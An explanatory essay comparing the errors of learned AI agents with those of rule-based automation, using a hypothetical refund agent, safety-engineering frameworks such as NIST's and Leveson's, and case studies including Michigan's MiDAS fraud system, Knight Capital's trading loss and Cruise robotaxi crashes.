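# How the errors of learned decision-making agents differ from those of rule-based automation

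## What rule-based automation and learned agents are, and what counts as an error

Rule-based automation is software that makes decisions by following conditions and steps that people wrote out explicitly. Examples include a payroll program and a spam filter built from a list of banned words. A learned agent is a system that chooses its actions using a mapping it acquired from data or reward, which its makers did not write out. The software that steers a self-driving car can be a learned agent, but most current evidence about learned agents concerns those built around a large language model, which is a neural network that learned from text to predict what comes next.

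The older office technology is robotic process automation, which links several programs into a fixed workflow using hand-made rules. Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, pointed out that it struggles where the next step depends on what a text means, and they used a language model at those points. Their demonstration handles a spreadsheet of a company's business lines. The workflow posts a line's profit to a chat channel if the line sells to consumers, and emails a report to the manager if it sells to other firms. GPT-4 read each description and picked the branch without a hand-written condition to tell the two apart, while ordinary code did most of the rest. One product can therefore contain both kinds of decision-making, so the distinction applies more clearly to single decisions than to whole systems.

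European law makes a similar but slightly different distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that runs only on rules people defined but count expert systems as AI, including early medical ones that drew diagnoses from knowledge doctors had encoded. People wrote that knowledge down, so those systems are rule-based by the definition above. The guidelines also exclude a program that forecasts customer-support times from a past average, even though its answer comes from data.

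### One refund policy, two systems

A shop that automates its refunds might have a policy of allowing them within 30 days, for unopened goods, up to $200. This policy is the system's specification, which is a statement, complete or not, of what the system should and must not do. A programmer can turn it into a few lines of code.

```
if days_since_order <= 30 and unopened and price <= 200:
    pay refund
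else:
    refuse
```

The programmer has already had to interpret the wording. "Within 30 days" doesn't specify when the count starts, and this version counts from the order date. No program can compute "unopened" from a database, so someone in the warehouse has to look at the box and tick a field. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against rules, breaks each written rule into predicates, single conditions that are either true or false. For each predicate, the designer must choose whether to use code or a judge (in that paper, a call to a model). Code can check the days and dollars, but "unopened" needs a judge. In the shop's script the warehouse worker is that judge, so the script needs no judgement of its own.

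The learned version has different parts. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which names refund approval as a typical job for an agent, lists three: a model, tools the model can call, and instructions. In the shop the instructions contain the policy, and the tools look up orders, pay refunds and hand cases to a member of staff. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, also use a refund dispute as their running example, and they follow it down to the arithmetic. Software around the model joins the customer's message, the order record and the policy into one long text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

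p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more concentrated on the likeliest tokens when it is low. A decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. When the output is a tool call, the surrounding software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature (T) of 1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. Suppose the top-scoring token begins a call to the refund tool and the others begin a refusal, a handover to staff and a question to the customer. A decoder that samples from these probabilities would then start something other than a refund in about 36% of runs. At T = 0.5, the figure falls to 13%.

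In an ordinary claim, a customer orders a $60 jumper on 1 March and returns it unopened on 12 March. The script compares 11 days with 30, finds the tick, compares $60 with $200, and pays. The agent looks up the order and should also pay, because the policy and the record both support a refund, so nobody could tell from the outside which system had handled the claim.

The awkward claim concerns an $80 kettle, also ordered on 1 March. The parcel went astray and arrived on 29 March. Before it arrived, the customer asked about it in the shop's chat, and a staff member promised that the 30 days would run from delivery. The customer asks for a refund on 6 April, with the box unopened. The script counts 36 days from the order date and refuses, without using the delivery date or the promise. If the lookup tool works, the text the agent reads contains both, along with a policy that sets a 30-day limit.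 The agent might pay, refuse or hand the case to staff, and no written condition determines which.

The policy does not specify whether chat staff may extend the window, and a refusal is wrong only if they may. In that case, an agent that saw the promise and refused anyway has made an error of judgement, meaning that it chose wrongly although it had the information needed to choose correctly. If the chat log never reached the agent, the refusal is just as bad for the customer, but the problem is in the lookup.

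A delegated decision is a choice the system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. If a clerk confirms each refund, the system only recommends. The European Commission likewise treats a recommendation as a decision once a system applies it automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more narrowly. It includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability, and normally reserves the word for tasks more complex than a software subroutine could handle. Under the broader definition, both the shop's script and its agent make delegated decisions, so they can be compared.

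Authority is the set of actions, data and tools that the person delegating a task has allowed the system to use. If the shop forbids the agent to pay out more than $200, the agent exceeds its authority by refunding $240, even to a customer who deserves it. Refunding $80 for an opened kettle is a bad choice, but it is within the agent's authority. Authority is easy to confuse with the specification because the $200 limit can appear in both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory paper, scores breaches of authority separately from the quality of the agent's choices, so a breach that happens to serve the owner's aims never offsets a bad choice elsewhere.

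### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant without causing an error, and many errors never lead to a failure.

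In the refund script, the fault is the line that counts from the order date. It stays dormant while parcels arrive promptly. When the kettle arrives four weeks late, the program marks the claim as expired (an error) and the customer receives a refusal (a failure). If a clerk had caught the error before the message went out, it would not have led to a failure.

The script did what the policy literally required, but it still failed under the definition used by Avižienis and colleagues, which also counts a service as failed when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Without that clause, rule-based automation could go wrong only through bugs, and the comparison with agents would leave out every harsh or absurd result of a faithfully executed rule.

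The same vocabulary carries over to agents, with some strain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied it to 95 failed runs of systems built on language models. They write a task's specification as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the outcome to reach, I the conditions that must hold throughout, A the authorised actions and B the budget. For the refund agent, G might be a correctly settled claim, I a ban on paying the same order twice, A the three tools with their limits, and B twenty tool calls. They then classify where each failure began. A refusal of the kettle could fall into at least four of their classes:

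- a specification fault, if the shop's instructions were defective and the agent could not have known;
- an integration fault, if the chat log was in the agent's input and the agent misread or dropped it;
- a fabrication, if the agent asserted that the box was open when nothing in the record showed it;
- a decision fault, if the agent had adequate information and chose wrongly all the same.

A decision fault is, in plainer terms, an "error of judgement". Cases can be hard to classify this way. The annotators in the study were copies of Anthropic's Claude model, and in a pilot they disagreed about the classes until the researchers gave them a decision tree. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) counted 53,382 decision faults, in which one of 14 systems had every fact right but took the wrong action.

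Other terms describe errors across many cases or steps. Consistency is the degree to which a system decides the same case the same way on repeated runs. Correlated errors occur together because cases, copies or systems share a cause. For example, after a postal strike, the refund script would refuse every customer whose parcel took more than a month. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it handles in use, as when a clothes shop starts to sell phones. In a task with many steps, the hazard rate is the chance that the task fails at the next step, given that it has not failed so far.

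### Why randomness is not the dividing line

Rule-based tools are usually deterministic and learned agents usually are not, so the two are often distinguished this way. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), for example, characterises rule-based tools by their "deterministic nature". But determinism doesn't define the difference, because a rule-based system can be non-deterministic and a learned agent can be deterministic.

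The shop could add a line to its script that sends one claim in twenty, chosen at random, to the warehouse for inspection. Identical claims would then sometimes be handled differently, but anyone could explain each outcome by pointing to that line.

Conversely, a network can run deterministically once its training has finished. The decoder can always take the highest-scoring token, or it can sample with a random-number generator whose starting state the operator fixes. Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies with the same weights, text and generator state compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they choose the same token. They then have the same text and generator state for the next token, and so on to the end.

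The argument depends on equal inputs yielding exactly equal scores, and on commercial servers they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. Once the researchers had fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

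Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) later built a system for running language models, described in *Vosti*, and proved that a request's scores do not depend on what else the server is doing. The proofs are machine-checked and rest on some stated assumptions about the underlying software. The system passed all 5,488 of their bit-for-bit comparisons. They also compared it with existing software on two models, and on one of them every "deterministic" production setting they tried showed mismatches.

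Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Qin and colleagues say explicitly that determinism is not a specification of correctness. Deployed agents do vary from run to run, which causes its own problems, but an agent without that variation could still refuse the kettle on every replay. It could also treat two customers with identical facts differently because one worded their message more politely, which makes it a different input. The script would treat both customers the same because it doesn't use the wording of the message.

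The two systems differ in how far an investigator can trace a wrong output. With the script, the investigator can check three places: the written condition may be wrong, as with the order date; the input may be bad, as when the warehouse ticks "unopened" for an opened box; or the execution may go wrong, as when a server crash causes a second payment. Once the investigator finds a wrong condition, a database query will list everyone else it affected.

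Many agent errors can also be traced to a specific fault, such as an outdated policy in the instructions or a lookup tool that returned nothing. The distinctive errors are wrong choices made when the instructions, inputs and execution were all in order. If the system is deterministic, an engineer can replay such a choice exactly, but the replay consists of an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and nobody wrote any of them to mean "count from the order date". To learn which other customers would be treated the same way, the engineer generally has to run their cases.

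The contrast between rule-based automation and learned agents is weaker in practice than in principle. OpenAI recommends agents partly for cases where rulesets have become so intricate that updating them is costly or error-prone. Finding the condition that caused an error in such a ruleset may take weeks, but the error can still be traced to one.

### Rules, people and perfect decisions

"Agents make too many mistakes" can mean that they make more mistakes than the rules they replace, more than a person would make, or any at all. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

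*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) explains why language models are hard to compare with either rules or people. Traditional process software was designed on the assumption that each step would be done either by a person, whose judgement the firm trusted and reviewed afterwards, or by a script, whose output the firm could easily check against the specification. A language model's output can look as orderly as a script's but be wrong in substance, such as a correctly formatted severity rating that misstates the facts. Checks designed for scripts will tend to pass such output, and the firm may have no reason to trust the model as it would an experienced employee.

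The comparisons can give very different results. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 resemble the kettle claim.

| Who decides | Wrong on 950 ordinary claims | Wrong on 50 awkward claims | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Clerk | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The agent makes 11 fewer errors than the script and 9 more than the clerk. It also gets 19 ordinary claims wrong that the script would have decided correctly, so those customers are worse off despite the lower total. The right baseline depends on what the shop would otherwise do. If it already passes disputed claims to a clerk, and the awkward claims are the ones customers dispute, then the agent should be compared with the script and the clerk together, who on these figures get only 8 wrong.

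A perfect decision contains no errors by definition, but comparing other decisions with it requires a test oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to tell whether an output is right, such as an answer key. The policy itself can serve as the oracle for the jumper, but for the kettle, someone at the shop first has to decide whether a promise made in the chat binds the shop.

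## Three views: new kinds of error, old design faults, or falling error rates

Suppose the shop's agent reads the promise about the kettle and still refuses the refund. The manager could add a check for that sort of mistake. She could clarify in the policy when the shop must honor a promise made in the chat. Or she could count the year's mistakes and keep the agent if it made fewer than the script did.

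Each response fits a wider view of how learned agents' errors compare with those of rule-based automation. Adding a special check fits the novelty view that learned agents fail in ways that rule-based systems don't, and so need their own safeguards. Rewriting the policy fits the continuity view that software has always done harm by following bad specifications in badly designed organisations, and that a learned component changes little. Counting mistakes fits the error-rate view, whose holders care how often and how badly a system errs and expect more capable systems to err less.

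### The novelty view

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a moderate version of this position. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, calls the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique" compared with those of traditional software. As of August 2026, NIST was revising the framework but had not replaced it. In July 2025, the White House requested changes that include removing references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change, which have little to do with software errors.

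Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" in AI. Some, such as privacy and the cost of computing, have little to do with wrong decisions. Four that can cause them are easy to picture in the refund shop.

| Risk on NIST's list | How it could affect the agent | Nearest equivalent in the script |
|---|---|---|
| The data may not represent the intended use | The model learned from disputes at shops with looser policies | The programmer assumed that parcels arrive promptly |
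| Data become outdated | The model learned consumer law before a reform | The $200 limit dates from before a price rise |
| Changes during training may alter performance | A new version treats rude messages differently, though nobody intended that | An edit to one condition affects only the claims that depend on it |
| It is hard to decide what to test | Customers can word the same claim in endless ways | A tester can try 30 and 31 days, then $200 and $201 |

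The data problems have close equivalents in the script, while the retraining and testing problems look more distinctive. NIST does not say which of its 14 risks are new and which have only increased. The distinction matters because an increased risk may need only more of an existing safeguard.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain why a difference in kind would call for new safeguards. Societies have spent centuries learning to catch human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stay inside the patient. Such precautions work because human mistakes follow patterns. People err at the edges of their knowledge and when they are tired, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. The mistakes of early-2025 language models, by contrast, were scattered across subjects and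 worded with full confidence, so a firm that wanted a model's help with a business problem had to make sure it wouldn't "forget what money is".

Schneier and Sanders compared AI with people, and only part of the contrast holds between AI and scripts. A script's mistakes cluster more tightly than a person's, because a faulty condition affects exactly the claims that meet it. If agents' mistakes are scattered, agents differ more from scripts than from people in this respect. But scripts don't signal doubt either. The refund script refused the kettle claim exactly as it would refuse a hopeless one, whereas the agent at least had the option of passing it to staff. Schneier and Sanders also concede that people share some of AI's strangeness, since rewording a survey question changes people's answers, just as rewording a prompt can change a model's.

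Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to the US highway safety agency, drew similar conclusions from cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argued that the software in these cars makes a statistical guess at the next steering input, much as a language model guesses the next word. One unexpected result was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and Cummings called the cause a mystery.

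A crash in June 2022 comes closer to an error of judgement. A robotaxi run by Cruise began a left turn across traffic on a path that would have worked, but it stopped halfway through, in the intersection, because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. That car was going too fast to turn and hit the robotaxi. The robotaxi may have measured the other car's speed, in which case it had the information it needed and still chose wrongly.

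Put together, the case for novelty runs as follows:

1. A safeguard works only if it fits the pattern of the mistakes it has to catch.
2. Safeguards for rule-based software rely on engineers being able to read the conditions, foresee where they will go wrong and correct one without disturbing the rest. Safeguards for people rely on the known patterns of human error.
3. Agents acquire their behaviour from data, and their mistakes fit neither pattern.
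4. Agents therefore need safeguards designed around their own mistakes.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Phantom braking shows that engineers failed to predict a behaviour and then struggled to explain it, which also happens with large conventional programs. A count of complaints doesn't measure how often the cars braked wrongly. To support the premise properly, someone would have to compare how well engineers can predict the errors of both kinds of system on the same task.

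Cummings's views don't all fit this camp either. She also argues that self-driving cars shift human error from driving to coding the AI, and that a car that stops safely when its software can't handle a situation can still block an emergency vehicle. Both points would fit the continuity view.

### The continuity view

Most people who hold this view draw on Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* criticised the habit of explaining accidents as chains of failures, each causing the next. Such explanations suit simple machines with parts that break, but they miss accidents in which every part works as designed and the harm comes from how the parts interact. She counted the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander among these accidents.

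Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) develops an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem.

- A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain. In one of Leveson's examples, a chemical reactor, the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open.
- A control structure is the hierarchy that enforces the constraints, from legislators and regulators through managers and engineers down to operators and software. Each level restricts the one below and needs feedback from it.
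- A process model is a controller's picture of whatever it controls. The controller may be a person or a program, and accidents often happen when the picture doesn't match reality.

In the reactor case, nobody had told the software engineers that the water valve had to open first, and they apparently thought the order made no difference. An investigator using STAMP would therefore ask which constraint was missing and who should have supplied it, rather than stop at the valves and the code.

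*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied this to AI and set out four conditions for control: the controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of the process. The refund script fails the observation condition because it never reads the delivery date. Its model is also wrong because it treats the order date as the delivery date. The agent can observe both the delivery date and the promise. If it still refuses the refund, an analyst would suspect its model of the refund process, which is much harder to inspect than the script's.

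Leveson also separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component satisfies its specification over time and under given conditions, so an engineer can measure it for a single valve, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives AI weather forecasts as an example of an unreliable component that does little harm, because real-time measurements correct the errors and pilots train for sudden changes. By contrast, a highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority.

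Leveson's main empirical claim is that nearly all serious software accidents in the preceding twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Requirements are the part of a specification that describes what programmers should build. As harder evidence, Leveson cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Those that affected safety arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because engineers misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system.

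The argument can be set out like this:

1. Harm occurs when a system fails to enforce a constraint on how its parts behave together.
2. The parts can all meet their specifications while the whole breaks the constraint, and most serious software accidents have had causes of this sort.
3. Replacing a script with a learned agent leaves those causes in place. Requirements are still incomplete, feedback still goes missing, and managers still want to cut costs.
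4. Most harm from agents will therefore have familiar causes, and the familiar remedies will apply: identify the dangerous states, write constraints that exclude them, and give someone the means to enforce the constraints.

The organisational part of Leveson's argument, which follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, is that systems under cost pressure tend to drift towards higher risk, and that the drift is predictable enough to prevent. In the shop, for example, a clerk at first reviews every refund the agent proposes. The agent does well and the clerk has other work, so by spring she reviews one in twenty. No single decision made the process dangerous, and no component broke, but nobody would now catch a run of bad refusals.

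*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) restates the position for current AI and rejects the assumption that AI is so novel that safety engineers must start from scratch. One of its examples is a learned model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. The model's developers used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, and a hand-written formula based on cost would have had the same fault.

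A weaker version of the continuity view presumes that AI risks extend older ones unless someone proves otherwise. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors advised NIST to take this view before it wrote its framework, according to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). They accepted some exceptions. A weakness in a learned model may be inherent in how it learned its task, unlike a conventional security hole, which can be catalogued and patched. NIST eventually published a separate framework for AI.

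Decision faults are the hardest cases for this view, because the agent's instructions were adequate and no requirement was missing. Leveson's followers can reply that an agent that breaks its specification is an unreliable component, and that engineers have always had to build safe systems from such components. Engineers traditionally did this by installing duplicates, but Leveson herself argues that duplication works poorly for software. In flight tests of one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems came from the system that managed the duplicates. Duplicate agents might not help much either if they run on the same model and make correlated errors.

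Dobbe grants that AI is an unusually hard case. He borrows Leveson's phrase "curse of flexibility" for the way software escapes the physical limits that used to keep machines simple enough to understand. He considers generative AI the extreme case because its makers cannot inspect how it works, and he concludes that many safety-critical settings should do without general-purpose AI altogether. So the claim that a learned component "changes little" is about the causes of harm and does not imply that agents are about as safe as scripts.

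### The error-rate view

Holders of this view start from the choice that a shop, a hospital or a car maker actually faces:

1. Every method of deciding many cases gets some of them wrong, so a fair comparison weighs one set of errors against another.
2. People can't write a rule for every exception, so a ruleset for an open-ended task stops improving while many errors remain.
3. Learned systems can keep improving on the exceptions as their makers add data and build more capable models.
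4. For open-ended tasks, learned systems will therefore do less harm in the end, even if their remaining mistakes look strange.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, argued for the second and third premises in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. He wrote that for many real problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the desired behaviour than to write a program that produces it. Recognising pedestrians is one example, since nobody has managed to write down what they all look like. OpenAI reasons similarly when it advises using agents where rulesets have become too intricate to maintain.

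Karpathy also conceded in his essay that learned software can fail in unintuitive and embarrassing ways. He suggested that people would often accept this, given a choice between a model they understand that is right 90% of the time and one they don't understand that is right 99% of the time. The second model would make a tenth as many errors. But in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

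Developers of driverless cars apply the same reasoning to deaths and injuries. Waymo, for instance, publishes its robotaxis' crash rates alongside those of human drivers. Cummings criticises a cruder argument, made by some advocates, that human drivers cause 94% of crashes and that removing them would therefore make the roads safer. The figure comes from the highway safety agency, which had warned that a driver's error was only the last event in the causal chain and not necessarily the cause of the crash. The comparison of crash rates doesn't depend on what share of human crashes was the driver's fault, as long as it covers the same roads under the same conditions.

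Severity enters through a simple sum. If an error of type k has probability p_k and cost c_k, the expected harm per case is

H = Σ_k p_k c_k

In the shop's imaginary figures, the script got 40 awkward claims wrong, and the agent got 10 awkward and 19 ordinary ones wrong. Let a be the cost of an error on an ordinary claim and b the cost of an error on an awkward one. The agent does less harm if

19a + 10b < 40b

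which means that a must be less than about 1.6b. The shop might well think that refusing a plainly valid claim is twice as bad as mishandling a debatable one, and then the script is the better choice despite its higher total. Now suppose a better model halves both of the agent's error counts. The agent then wins as long as a is below about 3.7b. This is how capability is supposed to settle the matter: with few enough errors, the agent comes out ahead under almost any reasonable weighting.

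But the formula needs probabilities, and critics doubt that anyone has them for the errors that matter most. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual components, then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. The calculation leaves out interactions between components, poor maintenance and anything the designers failed to imagine. This is a strong objection to risk estimates built from component scores, including a model's benchmark score, but a weaker one to crash rates from real roads, which already include the effects of maintenance, remote staff, other drivers and bad weather. Still, there may be too little crash data on rare disasters, and next year's conditions may not resemble last year's.

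Dobbe also argues against the belief that larger models are better. Models have become far more capable since he wrote in February 2025, but his distinction between reliability and safety doesn't depend on capability stalling. A more capable refund agent would still be working from a policy that doesn't specify whether chat staff can extend the deadline.

### What all three accept, and where they part

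One crash shows how much the views overlap. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings reports that, according to the company, the car's software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended. It also rejected data from the car's lidar, a laser sensor, which had detected the bus correctly.

On the novelty view, this was a learned system failing on an unfamiliar input in a way that surprised experts, who had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with those sensors. On Leveson's account, the process model didn't match the process, and no constraint forced the car to brake when the lidar detected an obstacle. Someone who holds the error-rate view would ask how often these cars hit buses, how often human drivers do, and whether the next version of the software still makes the mistake. These readings are compatible,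 and an engineer at Cruise could have acted on all of them.

The three camps agree that rule-based software has done serious harm and that learned systems sometimes fail in ways their makers didn't foresee. None thinks a good benchmark score is enough to show that a system is safe to use. NIST stresses novelty but also describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that people and social conditions shape how they behave, which is much of what Leveson's followers argue. Dobbe, on the continuity side, concedes that AI's flexibility and its "associated failure modes" make safe design difficult, and Karpathy accepts that the failures can be strange.

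What remains in dispute is largely a matter of proportion, and evidence can bear on it through the following questions:

1. How much harm do written rules cause when software follows them exactly? The more there is, the weaker the case for treating rule-based automation as the safe baseline.
2. Can an agent make harmful mistakes that no written rule could produce, even with adequate instructions and information? If such mistakes are common, the continuity view leaves out something important.
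3. As a long task goes on, does the hazard rate rise, fall or stay level? An agent that notices and repairs its own slips might become safer with each step, while one that builds on them would become more dangerous.
4. Do more capable models make fewer errors across many separate decisions, and do their remaining errors occur independently? The error-rate view needs the first to be true. Correlated errors would make an average rate a poor guide to the worst day.
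5. How many trials does it take to show that a disastrous error is rare enough? If the number is beyond anyone's reach, the sum of probabilities and costs can't settle the cases where most is at stake.
6. Do agents that pass their tests go on to make the same errors in use, and do they do so more than rule-based systems that pass theirs? NIST's worries about testing suggest that they do.
7. When engineers put fixed rules around an agent, which errors disappear and which remain? Leveson's approach predicts large gains from well-chosen constraints. Errors of judgement that fall within the agent's authority are the likeliest to survive.

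## Mistakes made by following written rules

A script like the shop's can fail in at least five ways. The refund examples included a wrong rule, bad input and an execution fault such as a server crash. There can also be no rule for a case, as with the promise about the kettle. Finally, rules that are sensible by themselves can interact badly. Suppose the shop also refunds any parcel that hasn't arrived after 21 days. If a kettle arrives on day 25 and the customer returns it unopened on day 28, she gets two refunds.

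Real failures often combine several of these mistakes. Official records describe two failures in unusual detail, one in a state benefits system and one in a stock-trading program.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system cost $47 million, and a state report described it as operating "efficiently and without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

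A federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It ran on logic trees, which are branching sets of written conditions. The opinion describes the fully automatic version of the process:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed, and flagged discrepancies.
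2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days for people who used the website and 14 for those who used paper.
3. If no reply came in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even from a claimant who indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
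5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it arranged to intercept her tax refunds. The agency could then take money from her wages.

The worst rule in MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, treated a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. The agency was accusing people of intentional fraud, but the system could not determine what they had intended.

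The discrepancies could be false too. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly across the weeks, according to an earlier opinion in the litigation (*Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, on the legal database vLex). A worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose her job and truthfully claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The formula would spread her $6,000 over all 13 weeks, at about $462 a week, so she would appear to have hidden wages in the seven weeks when she claimed benefits.

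Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the case its name, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she didn't answer it. A year later it found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she hadn't known about the questionnaire, though she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A staff member had opened her case, but the fraud finding still followed from the rule about unanswered questionnaires.

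Protesting on time did not always stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting money. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it reviewed the information he had sent and declared its earlier findings "null and void". It later returned his money.

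A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that the software only propose decisions, with an examiner reviewing each one, and that the questionnaire make clear that people had to answer. The agency did neither. But some of CSG's other advice could have encouraged wrongful findings. It favoured spreading income across weeks when better information was missing, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. The company that coded MiDAS took the logic trees from the agency. Staff who decided cases by hand used the same trees, so they could repeat the software's mistakes. The people accused often learned of the finding too late to object, because the notices went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked.

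The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the state agreed to review them under a later settlement. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, about 44,000 in all. The investigators may have received different sorts of cases, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much they helped.

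Some reports give higher error rates. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gave 93%, based on an early review of only some of the cases. Another report gave 92%, the share of appeals that claimants had won, but people who appeal aren't a random sample. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS was right that the agency had overpaid the claimant but wrong that the claimant had intended fraud.

Investigators could trace the errors to the rules because people had written the rules down. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. Quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, the claimant supplied new information, and in 7.5% the agency had received the relevant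 information after deciding. Staff reversed the averaging cases unless the employer provided weekly figures. Employers were often reluctant to provide them, so some claimants in the reversed cases may actually have hidden wages.

The system's logs also helped, because MiDAS put the word "batch" beside any change it had made to a case by itself. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. The judge noted that every change in her file had "batch" beside it, and that the changes had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

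### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

MiDAS ran for 22 months before the agency turned off its automatic findings. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the event.

Knight's order router filled each customer's order, called a parent order, by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. Power Peg, an old part of the router's code, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

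Seven years later, Knight needed new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The company reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. It planned to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new code instead. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg sent child orders continuously because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to the router. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

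The missed server was an execution fault, and it became ruinous because the reused flag and the moved counter interacted. Both changes made sense to the programmers who made them. The accident is close to the kind Leveson describes, in which harm comes from how working parts combine.

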